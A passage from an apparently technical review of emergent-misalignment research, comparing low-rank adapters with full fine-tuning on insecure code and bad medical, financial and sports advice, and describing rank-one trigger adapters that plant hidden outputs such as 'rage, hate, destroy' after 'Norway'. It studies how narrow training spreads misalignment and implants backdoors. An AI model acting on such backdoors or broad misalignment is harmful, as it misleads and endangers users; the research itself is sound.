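where the singular values σ run from largest to smallest, and the singular vectors u and v are output and input directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues compared these vectors before and after training. They found that adapters create "intruder dimensions". *Beyond LoRA* (2026) defines one as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine with every original singular vector is below a small threshold, whatever its sign. Many of the ten strongest directions in adapter-trained matrices were intruders, and none were under full fine-tuning. The singular value of an intruder also grew during training, which is what one would expect if the adapter keeps reinforcing a direction it has started to use.

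Intruder dimensions might help explain why low-rank updates affect unrelated prompts, since a strong new direction can influence the output in many contexts. They also seem to matter outside the training task. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026), a later paper on adapter compression, cites Shuttleworth's group for the finding that weakening these directions can reduce forgetting. But the link between intruder dimensions and misalignment is speculation.

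### What the rank of an update can mean

An adapter's rank is a limit set before training. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so researchers have to measure how many directions the finished update uses. Biderman and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the update's squared size, and got 10 to 100 times the usual adapter ranks. They point out that low-rank solutions may still exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't typically find them, and that reproducing the weights may take a higher rank than doing the task. They made the measurement only for long training on raw code, not for fine-tuning on instructions.

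Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows that the answer depends heavily on how rank is measured. Let σᵢ be the update's singular value in direction i, and let pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) be that direction's share of the update's squared size, or energy. The table applies five measures to an invented update with 1,000 directions, ten of which have singular value 10 and the rest 1. It also gives Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B after full fine-tuning on instructions, and for random matrices of the same shapes. All values are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

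| Measure | Definition | Invented update | Real update | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% of the largest | 100 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ | 88 | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 80 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 | 38.1 | 75.4 |
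| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.0 | 9.7 | 43.6 |

The invented update has ten strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Measures that count directions put it near full rank because most of its directions are in the tail, while the stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the energy. The real update has a similar but weaker pattern. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices, but most of the energy is still in the tail. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

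Whether full fine-tuning makes high-rank updates depends on how rank is measured. In Altaf's small Qwen model, the stable rank of the update to a query matrix was about 29 out of a possible 896. That is less than the limit of a rank-32 adapter, so the two kinds of update look comparable by this measure. They are far apart by the threshold count, which can't exceed 3.6% of the possible rank for a rank-32 adapter on a matrix of that size.

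A concentrated update does not necessarily mean that the model learned something simple. The most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from training on text with its words in random order, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Numerical precision can also distort the measurements. Altaf's first runs stored the weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding erased so many small steps that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

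The strength of a direction is also a poor guide to what it does. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with mismatched worked solutions, which cut its accuracy on a standard test from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then split the rank-16 update into its singular directions and tested different subsets. The strongest directions did most of the harm, those in the middle helped, and the weakest had little effect. They also compressed an adapter for Mistral-7B in two ways that distorted its weights by about the same amount. One version kept 86% of the improvement from training, and the other kept only 3%. Researchers therefore can't tell from an update's rank or size whether its effects are broad, and also have to look at the model's activations and answers.

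### Movement along the misalignment direction

Drake and Eberstadt compared adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning on insecure code. The cosine similarity between the drift in activations and the misalignment direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. For random directions it was about zero.

Even the largest of these cosines, 0.17, means that only about 3% of the drift's squared length lay along the misalignment direction. Far more of it lay along the direction from the original base model to the instruct model. Both methods moved the instruct model back toward the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether the training code was insecure or secure. The fully fine-tuned models moved back as far as the others without becoming misaligned, so losing some of the instruct training is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

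Drake and Eberstadt argue that full fine-tuning is not the high-rank limit of an adapter because the cosine changes sign between the two. But they tested adapters only up to rank 64, and the cosine fell by 0.06 between ranks 32 and 64. If it fell by the same amount with each further doubling, it would be −0.01 at rank 128 and −0.07 at rank 256, well within the range they found for full fine-tuning. This extrapolation is only a guess, since they ran one seed per rank, but so is the assumption that the cosine stays positive. Training an adapter of rank 256 or 512 on the same data would be a much better test.

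They also examined the weights directly, using a measure they call enrichment. It compares how strongly an update projects onto the misalignment direction with how strongly a random update of the same size does. A value of 1 is expected by chance. The table shows both measures for the instruct model.

| Method and training data | Cosine of drift with the misalignment direction | Enrichment of the weight update |
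|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, insecure code | +0.112 | 3.68 |
| Rank-32 adapters, secure code | +0.001 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.073 | 1.43 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.065 | 1.45 |

Training on insecure code instead of secure code more than doubled the enrichment with adapters but made no difference with full fine-tuning. These enrichment figures pool four seeds. The cosines are averages over four seeds for full fine-tuning but come from a single seed for the adapters.

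Full fine-tuning moved the instruct model against the misalignment direction by almost the same amount on secure code as on insecure code. The difference averaged −0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.032 across seeds. The negative cosine therefore comes from the method, at least for code, and not from the harmful content, so it isn't evidence that full fine-tuning detected the misaligned solution and avoided it. The adapters' movement toward the direction does depend on the data, but full fine-tuning shows no sign of such movement.

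Drake and Eberstadt estimated the misalignment direction from models they had trained with adapters, including the one whose drift they then measured, so some of its positive cosine may result from how they estimated the direction. However, adapters trained on insecure code with four other seeds also moved toward the misalignment direction. The enrichment may also not be specific to misalignment. In a fully fine-tuned model trained on bad medical advice, a similar projection of the weights gave 2.40 for the misalignment direction and 2.00 for an unrelated sentiment direction, a result they treat as inconclusive. The contrast between insecure and secure code is therefore better evidence than the value of 3.68 alone.

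### Two tests for a hidden misaligned phase

A fully fine-tuned model could have been misaligned partway through training even if it ended up harmless. It might first have amplified the misalignment direction, as the adapters did, and then canceled that change once it had learned to write insecure code independently of that direction. In that case, full fine-tuning would behave like a low-rank adapter early in training and differ only later.

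To check for this, Drake and Eberstadt saved the model at eight points in one full fine-tuning run on insecure code and sampled 800 answers from each. Misalignment peaked at 0.75%, or six answers, at step 11, the earliest checkpoint. Only 159 of the 800 answers at that step were code, so a switch to code can't have hidden much misalignment. The matching run on secure code gave seven misaligned answers at the same step. A very brief misaligned phase before step 11 or between checkpoints remains possible, but nothing in the results suggests one.

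The same checkpoints slightly strengthen the weak evidence that full fine-tuning learned the narrow task. The rate of insecure code was too noisy to separate the two runs, and its highest value, 17.2%, came from the run on secure code. But at every checkpoint from step 20 onward, the judge's security score was 4 to 15 points lower in the run on insecure code. These scores are not independent, because they all come from one pair of runs, but they show a more consistent difference than the final scores alone.

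In the other test, Drake and Eberstadt looked for traces of a misaligned phase in the finished update. They kept only its strongest singular directions, added this truncated update to the original weights and measured the drift again. If weaker directions had been canceling an earlier move toward misalignment, removing them should have made the cosine positive. It was about −0.12 with one direction and −0.08 with either 32 directions or the full update. In the same test, the cosine was +0.14 for a rank-32 adapter and −0.04 for full fine-tuning on secure code.

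This rules out cancellation by the weak directions, but not cancellation among the strong ones. Singular values rank directions by size, not by when training created them. The checkpoints partly make up for this because they follow the order of training. Drake and Eberstadt also sampled answers from truncated models, and misalignment rose to at most 1.5%. The secure-code model showed a similar rise, so they consider this version of the test inconclusive.

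## Why bad medical advice spreads even under full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. When Drake and Eberstadt used the same method on bad medical advice, the misalignment spread widely.

| Data for full fine-tuning | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 21.25% | 22.12% |

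The instruct model gave one misaligned answer in 800 after training on insecure code and 177 in 800 after training on bad medical advice. The rate after good medical advice was low, so training on health questions is not the cause. Each figure comes from a single training run, but three runs on the 7B model with bad medical advice gave rates between 21.8% and 26.8%, so a gap of 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be luck.

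High capacity is therefore not enough to keep a behavior narrow. A fully fine-tuned model has enough capacity to learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior, but training did not produce that result.

The medical update also looks different from the insecure-code update. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest singular directions of the medical update, misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, and nearly reached the full rate. The same test on the insecure-code update had recovered almost no misalignment. Training on bad medical advice also amplified activations 9.5 times along the misalignment direction, compared with 2.6 times along an unrelated one. Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model against the misalignment direction, but evidently full fine-tuning doesn't do this on all data.

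### Explicit harm does not predict the amount of spread

Medical advice is overt data and insecure code is covert, so misalignment might rise with how openly the training text recommends harm. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with two other overt datasets from Turner and colleagues, which contain risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had 200 answers from each dataset rated for how explicit the harm was, independently of the fine-tuned models.

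| Data for full fine-tuning | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers, average of base and instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Sports advice is the most explicit dataset, but it caused less than a third as much misalignment as medical advice. With 1,600 answers per dataset, the sampling error is at most about two percentage points, which is too small to explain the gaps. But there was only one training run per model and dataset, and three advice datasets would fall in reversed order by chance one time in six. The table is therefore good evidence that misalignment doesn't rise steadily with explicitness, but weak evidence that it declines.

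The results are also compatible with a threshold, where explicit harm might be necessary for spread under full fine-tuning but something else determines how much the behavior spreads. All three datasets that recommend harm produced broad misalignment. Because insecure code is the only dataset made up of programs, the comparison can't separate the effect of covert harm from the effect of code.

Evidence from GPT-4o counts against the threshold. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the model on wrong advice in eight domains, with an obvious and a subtle version of each. The obvious answers were often cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtle ones were more technical, such as recommending aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds. Subtle advice caused slightly more misalignment on average. Scoring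 may explain part of this difference, since the grader excluded absurd answers and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, making the harm less obvious did not stop misalignment from spreading.

The form of the data may be another reason that training on bad advice caused more misalignment than training on code. The test questions ask for prose answers, and some, such as the one about making a quick buck, ask for advice. A model that had learned to give harmful advice would score as misaligned on these even if its behavior had not changed elsewhere. However, this cannot explain the differences among the three advice datasets. Financial advice seems closest to the quick-buck question, but it caused less misalignment than medical advice.

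Drake and Eberstadt don't report how often the models trained on the advice datasets gave bad advice in their own domains. If the sports model learned to give bad sports advice less reliably than the medical model learned to give bad medical advice, the table may rank the datasets by how strongly the models learned the behavior instead of how broadly it spread. A similar doubt applies to full fine-tuning on insecure code.

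### The distance and capacity account

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern with two variables, distance and capacity. Distance is how far broad misalignment is from the solution a dataset naturally leads to. Capacity is how much freedom the training method gives the model to learn a new, dedicated solution.

They propose two ways a model can become broadly misaligned. If the task is far from broad misalignment, they reason, as Cundy does, that a low-capacity update reuses the misaligned persona, while a high-capacity one builds a dedicated solution and the behavior stays narrow. If the task is near broad misalignment, fitting the data makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the capacity. On this account, insecure code would be a far task for Qwen2.5-32B and bad medical advice a near one.

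| Task | Low-rank adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (far) | Broad misalignment, measured (3.4%) | Almost none, measured (0.3%) |
| Bad medical advice (near) | Broad misalignment, predicted but not measured | Broad misalignment, measured (about 22%) |

They reached this account partly by ruling out three others. How explicitly harmful a dataset was did not predict how broadly its behavior spread. Penalizing the size of the update did not make the insecure-code behavior spread, and they found no misaligned phase early in training that full fine-tuning later reversed. Many other explanations remain, including that some datasets affect a model more strongly than others.

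The missing combination, medical advice with LoRA at 32B, would be a weak test because we would expect the same result under almost any explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues got 40% misaligned answers with 99% coherence from a 14B model in experiments with small adapters. Drake and Eberstadt say that Turner's group also used a low-rank adapter for its misaligned 32B model. If medical advice is just a potent dataset, it should spread with LoRA too.

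Fine-tuning on medical advice at a series of ranks would be more informative. If the advice spreads by the direct route, breadth should hardly depend on rank. But if low capacity favors broad solutions in general, models trained at lower ranks should show more out-of-domain misalignment at the same in-domain rate. That experiment would also show whether the effect of rank on insecure code is specific to covert data.

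The two-variable version does not easily explain why low-rank adapters trained on insecure code produced little misalignment in the 7B and 14B models, since capacity was low and the task was supposedly far. Drake and Eberstadt reply that in the 7B model, moving toward the persona does little to reduce the loss on insecure code. That may be right, but it adds a third condition, that the existing persona must also help with the task.

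The datasets produce different directions of misalignment, so there is no single point of broad misalignment that some are near and others far from. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a misalignment direction for each of the four datasets and compared them after rescaling the activations, so that directions with large ordinary variation would not dominate. The cosine was 0.27 between code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for every other pair. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The code direction is also closer to the medical direction than either the financial or the sports direction is. This fits poorly with an account that places code farthest away, but does not contradict it, because the account concerns where training on a dataset leads and these cosines compare models that are already misaligned.

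### GPT-4o, the apparent counterexample

Wang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They worked at OpenAI and, unlike the original team, could specify the training method. They fully fine-tuned the August 2024 release on 6,000 examples in batches of 64, which makes about 94 steps, compared with 1,500 in the original experiment. They give the learning rate only as a multiplier of 0.2, without the base rate, so the size of the steps is unknown. If a model became too incoherent, they used an earlier checkpoint.

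Drake and Eberstadt describe this as the same data and method as in their own experiment, but only the programming requests were the same. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write new secure and insecure answers to them. They also caution that a model instructed to give bad answers may leave traces of that instruction in its text, and that training on that text could then transfer the misalignment directly. But they also found emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for its own answers, so such traces can't be the whole cause, though they could still account for some of the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen.

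The scoring differed too. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader, and they drew a new answer whenever the first was off-topic, garbled, absurd or a refusal. Irrelevant code counted as off-topic, so it did not lower their misalignment rate. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because the misalignment rate of fully fine-tuned Qwen models was at most 1.6% even when only coherent prose answers were counted.

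Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is closer to broad misalignment for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-32B. As support, they cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared with 75% insecure code (4,500 examples), whereas 25% subtly wrong health advice (1,500 examples) was enough, so code is the weaker dataset for GPT-4o too.

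That order is weak evidence about distance, though, because it would be the same if code were weaker for any other reason. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates for code to how they generated the data and to the models' habit of answering in code. The order also doesn't show that code is close enough to misalign GPT-4o without a limit on capacity, which must be true for the account to hold.

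The account fits GPT-4o but doesn't yet explain it. Unless someone measures a dataset's distance beforehand, no result of full fine-tuning can contradict the account, because a dataset that produces broad misalignment is counted as near and one that doesn't is counted as far. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that they can't measure the distance for GPT-4o and offer their reading as a hypothesis.

OpenAI could test this hypothesis on GPT-4o. If insecure code is a near task for GPT-4o, low-rank adapters should spread the behavior about as broadly as full fine-tuning does when both produce it at the same rate in-domain. A large effect of rank would count against the hypothesis, since it would mean that capacity matters even for a near task.

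### Measuring distance before training

An independent measure of distance would let researchers use the account to make predictions about new models and datasets. Drake and Eberstadt tried a geometric measure, but it barely separated medical advice from code, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.0002 to 0.036. They could not apply it to the financial and sports data, which have no harmless versions for comparison. They rely instead on how much the loss changes along the misalignment direction. This orders all four datasets correctly, but they measured it on models that had already finished training.

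Wang and colleagues made a similar measurement on GPT-4o before fine-tuning it on the datasets. They added a "toxic persona" direction to its activations and recorded how the loss on each training set changed. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. The change in loss scored 0.91 as a classifier of correct and incorrect datasets, where 1 is perfect. A similar test could show whether insecure code is nearer for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-32B, although the sizes would be hard to compare across models with different activations. So far, the score shows only that the method can distinguish good data from bad, not that it can predict how far the behavior will spread or whether full fine-tuning will keep it narrow.

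The toxic persona direction came from a comparison with models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This makes it more practical to measure distance before fine-tuning, but the calculation still has to combine a direction with some information about the dataset.

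Gradients are one way to do that. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of harmful outputs from misaligned models. The reason to look there is simple. If a small training step on code moves the weights by −η·g(code), the loss on the harmful outputs changes by approximately

−η·g(code)·g(harm)

If the product of the two gradients is positive, learning the code also makes the harmful outputs more likely. This approximation holds only for small steps, so it may not apply to a dedicated solution that full fine-tuning learns later.

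Another possible explanation is that features for the trained behavior lie close to features for harmful behavior. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that this proximity predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. If two features have unit directions with cosine c, pushing the activations by an amount α along one also moves them by αc along the other. Strengthening a feature for insecure code could therefore strengthen a nearby feature for harmful behavior, even if no training example calls for that behavior.

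Proximity could serve as a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the outcome of training, because researchers can compare feature directions in the original model. But Drake and Eberstadt point out that Minegishi's group does not make breadth depend on the training method, so the group's result supports the account's claim about distance but doesn't test its claim about capacity. To test both claims, researchers would first measure proximity for several datasets in one model, then train on each dataset with low-rank adapters and, separately, with full fine-tuning. The account predicts a large difference between the methods for distant datasets and a small one for near datasets. In Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code should be more distant than all three kinds of advice.

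## What a rank-one adapter can and cannot learn

Cundy's hypothesis and the distance-and-capacity account both assume that a dedicated solution is hard to learn with a low-rank adapter. A rank-one adapter on a single matrix is the most restricted case, and it is simple enough that we can work out which behaviors it cannot learn.

### One output direction and one gate

For an input x, a rank-one adapter adds

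s·b(a·x)

to the output of its matrix, where a is the one input direction it reads and b the one output direction it adds. The product a·x is a single number that works as a gate: it determines how far the output moves along b, and whether it moves forward or backward.

The gate allows the adapter to be selective. Suppose every prompt activates a shared direction c with strength 1, and medical prompts also activate a perpendicular direction m with strength 1. Both directions have length 1. Two possible gates are:

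| Gate a | a·x on medical prompts | a·x on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c + 0.1m | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05c + 0.95m | 1.0 | 0.05 |

If b makes harmful advice more likely, the first adapter pushes almost as hard on a question about money as on one about medicine. The second pushes one-twentieth as hard, which is probably too little to change the answer. On medical prompts the two adapters are identical, so a training set with only medical prompts gives them the same loss. (Why training might leave the gate unused is a separate question.)

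A constant steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations on every input, so it changes the activations on other prompts as much as on medical ones. A rank-one adapter can act like a steering vector if it responds only to the shared direction c, but it can also act more strongly on medical prompts than on others, which a steering vector can't do.

The adapter has two limits. Because it has only one b, it can't push the output one way on medical prompts and in an unrelated direction on programming prompts. Its gate is also linear, so it can't open for medical prompts and for French prompts but stay closed for French medical prompts. If the gate is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either alone, it must be 2 with both. However, these limits apply only to a single matrix. Later layers can respond to the adapter's output in nonlinear ways, and adapters on several matrices can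 work together.

### Selective adapters in practice

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained 48 rank-one adapters on Qwen3.6-27B. Each adapter changed a single MLP matrix and had 22,528 parameters. It was trained to make the model write a few set words after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. For example, one adapter made the model write "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway". The trigger was a word for 32 adapters and a three-digit code for the other 16.

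| Trigger | Test prompts | How often the adapter fired |
|---|---|---|
| Word | New sentences with the trigger | 97.7% (125 of 128) |
| Word | Control sentences | 2.0% (38 of 1,920) |
| Code | New sentences with the trigger | 95.3% (183 of 192) |
| Code | Sentences with another adapter's code | 0.1% (3 of 2,880) |
| Code | Sentences with a near-miss code | 4.5% (26 of 576) |
| Code | Sentences with a random code | 0.0% (0 of 576) |

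A single rank-one adapter can therefore learn a narrow behavior. The figures for words may slightly overstate how well the adapters work, because the team used the held-out sentences to choose the final checkpoint for half of them. On a separate test set, the other half fired on 61 of 64 trigger prompts and 30 of 960 controls. One code failed to work reliably with any of three random seeds, so the team replaced it.

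The training data included many examples in which the adapter should not fire. The word adapters were trained on four clean continuations for every one with the set words, and a third of the clean examples contained other adapters' triggers. The code adapters were trained on wrong codes followed by the original model's own continuation. Such examples give a gate that opens everywhere a higher loss than a selective one. The insecure-code and bad-advice datasets contain no such examples.

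Without them, rank-one training can spread misbehavior. Rao and colleagues trained a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions much more often. Drake and Eberstadt got their 10.4% rate at rank one by training on insecure code with adapters on every matrix. These comparisons are not controlled, since the models and tasks differ, and writing three set words is much simpler than giving bad advice. But the results fit the algebra, which allows a rank-one update to have either narrow or broad effects.

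It is hard to tell from the gate vector alone which kind an adapter has learned. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a tool that writes text meant to activate a given direction strongly. For the gate vectors of the word adapters, 69% of the tool's samples named the trigger, though this figure uses whichever sign of the vector worked better. For the code adapters, no sample named the code, even though those adapters were highly selective.

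The variety of the training text also affects what the gate responds to. In an earlier run, all the word triggers appeared in one shared sentence pattern, and the tool recovered the trigger for only 5 of 16 adapters. It often returned the pattern's fixed words instead. When each trigger had sentences about its own subject, the tool returned the trigger in at least half the samples for 22 of 32 adapters.

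A rank-one adapter fixes the direction b only at the output of the matrix it adapts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues adapted the MLP up matrix, whose output the model multiplies, entry by entry, by other values that depend on the input. The change that reached the model's running activations had a cosine of about 0.63 with the direction that b alone would give. An adapter on the MLP down matrix adds its b directly to those activations, because no such multiplication follows it.

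*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) studies rank-one adapters and misalignment. According to Rao and colleagues, it found that differently fine-tuned models converge on similar representations of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt add that these directions can steer a model and that removing them has an effect. The study also includes a model with nine rank-one adapters, some carrying medical misbehavior and the rest general misbehavior. That model is directly relevant to selectivity, but neither Rao and colleagues nor Drake and Eberstadt give the method or numbers. This account relies only on their two papers because Soligo's paper is marked as not to be used here and a post about the work by the same researchers awaits the editor's confirmation.

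### Many gates at once

A model with rank-one adapters on every matrix is much less restricted. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) trained such adapters on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 448 adapters recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
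|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Because each adapter has one gate, Ward and colleagues could record 448 gate values at every token and check what made each one large. A language model rated 22% of the gates as responding to one clear thing, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. One gate responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. So training can produce gates that vary with the input even when nobody adds examples to force this. But these gates responded to tokens within reasoning text, and the researchers did not test whether they stayed closed in other domains.

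### Adapters that act like steering vectors

An adapter of higher rank can also end up using only one direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Out-of-context reasoning, a term Berglund and colleagues introduced in 2023, is when a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. In one task, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained the model to pick the risky option in a series of choices, without labeling it as risky, and then tested whether the model described itself as risk-seeking.

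One experiment recorded what a single-layer adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost exactly along one line, with pairwise cosines close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter was therefore using, in effect, a single output direction, although it could have used 64.

This similarity doesn't show that the adapter acted as a constant vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign, so any rank-one adapter would give the same result, even one with a gate of 1.0 on medical prompts and 0.05 elsewhere. The paper's summary describes the adapter as essentially adding a constant vector, but its detailed analysis is more cautious and leaves open that the addition may be conditional.

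Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a better test. Wang, Engels and colleagues did this using the adapter's main direction, with its length fixed at the average. On a task where the model had to identify an unnamed mathematical function from examples of its outputs, the vector worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but was more variable and generalized less well. Steering vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on the risk, function and location tasks.

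For functions and locations, though, they added the trained vector only at the code name for the hidden function or city, so the experimenters had supplied a gate by hand. For risky choices, they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the question. The risky-choice task is the clearest evidence that a vector added unconditionally can produce both the trained behavior and its spread.

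In a test of conditional behavior, the model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. With a vector added to the last token of every prompt, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so the conditional behavior must have come from the rest of the model.

Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. Each token has a query that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. The added vector may change the last token's query so that the token draws more information from the trigger when one is present. The trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries in every layer, which supports this explanation. Even a constant vector can therefore produce a narrow behavior if the original model already distinguishes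 the cases where the behavior should appear from those where it shouldn't, in a way the vector can use.

Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, which was the out-of-context part of this task. The experiment therefore shows that a constant vector can learn a condition, but not that it can make knowledge of the condition spread.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that, on reasoning tasks, trained steering vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Low-rank adapters closed most of the remaining gaps, which the paper attributes to their finer control over what they add. Adapters have both gates and extra output directions, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

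### The rank-one part of reinforcement learning updates

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) restricted updates to rank one after training, rather than before or during it as in the evidence so far. They took models trained with unrestricted reinforcement learning on mathematics and kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update. They then scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models kept about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

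On MATH-500, the rank-one version kept 100% of the full model's accuracy after reinforcement learning but only 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used on insecure code and bad advice. However, enlarging the strongest direction may have caused much of this difference. That direction held 19.3% of the update's norm after reinforcement learning and 7.7% after supervised fine-tuning, so Cai and colleagues had to enlarge it about 5-fold and 13-fold, respectively. The supervised update was also about 1,000 times larger to begin with. The enlarged direction probably damaged the model instead of just leaving out what it had learned, because an accuracy of 2.5% or less is far below what this base model reached early in reinforcement learning.

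The 2.5% figure isn't a limit on rank-one supervised training, since Ward and colleagues' rank-one adapters recovered most of the gain. They did so because training could search for a good rank-one solution from the start. Cutting a finished full fine-tuning update down to rank one only tests whether the gain happens to lie in the update's strongest direction.

Reinforcement learning seems to need little capacity. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used it to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while training only 13 numbers. They report that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The update from full fine-tuning can still have high rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that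 reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, yet its updates have over 99% of the maximum rank on average. As Altaf's measurements showed, the rank of an update reveals little about which directions matter.

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play a simple form of poker, and its MATH-500 score rose from 45% early in training to 77% at the end. The rank-one version also scored 77%, and it won 62% of its poker games, compared with 65% for the full model. In this case, the strongest directions were enough to produce a benefit well outside the training domain. The experiment does not show that their low rank caused the spread, because the full update raised the MATH-500 score just as much.

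Discarding the weaker directions did change other effects. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to five released reasoning models and tested them outside mathematics. In four models, scores fell by 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points on a safety test and also fell on two tests of general knowledge. The fifth model improved on all three tests, but its training had also included supervised stages.

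Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities outside the training domain. Another explanation is that enlarging one direction causes side effects that the original, more evenly spread update did not have. They could have tested between these explanations by keeping the strongest direction at its original size, or by enlarging a different direction by the same factor. Under either explanation, lower scores on unrelated tests measure damage to other abilities, not how broadly the trained behavior spreads.

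### What rank one forces and what it makes likely

A rank-one adapter can change its matrix's output along only one direction, whatever the context. If writing insecure code requires one kind of change for database queries and another for file permissions, a single adapter can't supply both separately. Training has to find one direction that helps with both, and a direction that general is more likely to affect other behavior. But if one direction is enough for the narrow behavior, as with the set words after "Norway", rank one doesn't prevent a narrow solution.

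Rank-one training at most tends to spread behavior broadly, and there is little evidence that it does so more than higher-rank training. Rao and colleagues found broad misalignment with rank-32 adapters as well as with their single rank-one adapter, so the comparison depends mainly on Drake and Eberstadt, who ran each rank only once. A more direct test would be to train single rank-one adapters on bad medical advice and record a·x on medical and other prompts. If a·x were far from zero on both, researchers could add ordinary answers to nonmedical questions to the training data and see whether the same adapter learned to keep a·x near zero on nonmedical prompts.

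## Whether rank changes breadth or only the strength of learning

Drake and Eberstadt had only one insecure-code model per rank, so they could not compare ranks at equal in-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to many strengths and examined how the in-domain and out-of-domain rates rise together.

They fine-tuned five instruction-following models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, Falcon Mamba and two sizes of Qwen2.5. To teach unsafe behavior, they used bad-advice data from Turner and colleagues on either medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a beginner skateboarder asks which trick to try first, and the answer recommends jumping down large flights of stairs without protective gear. They then tested each model in the domain it was trained on and in five others: cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs, social advice, and either medicine or extreme sports,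 whichever it had not seen in training.

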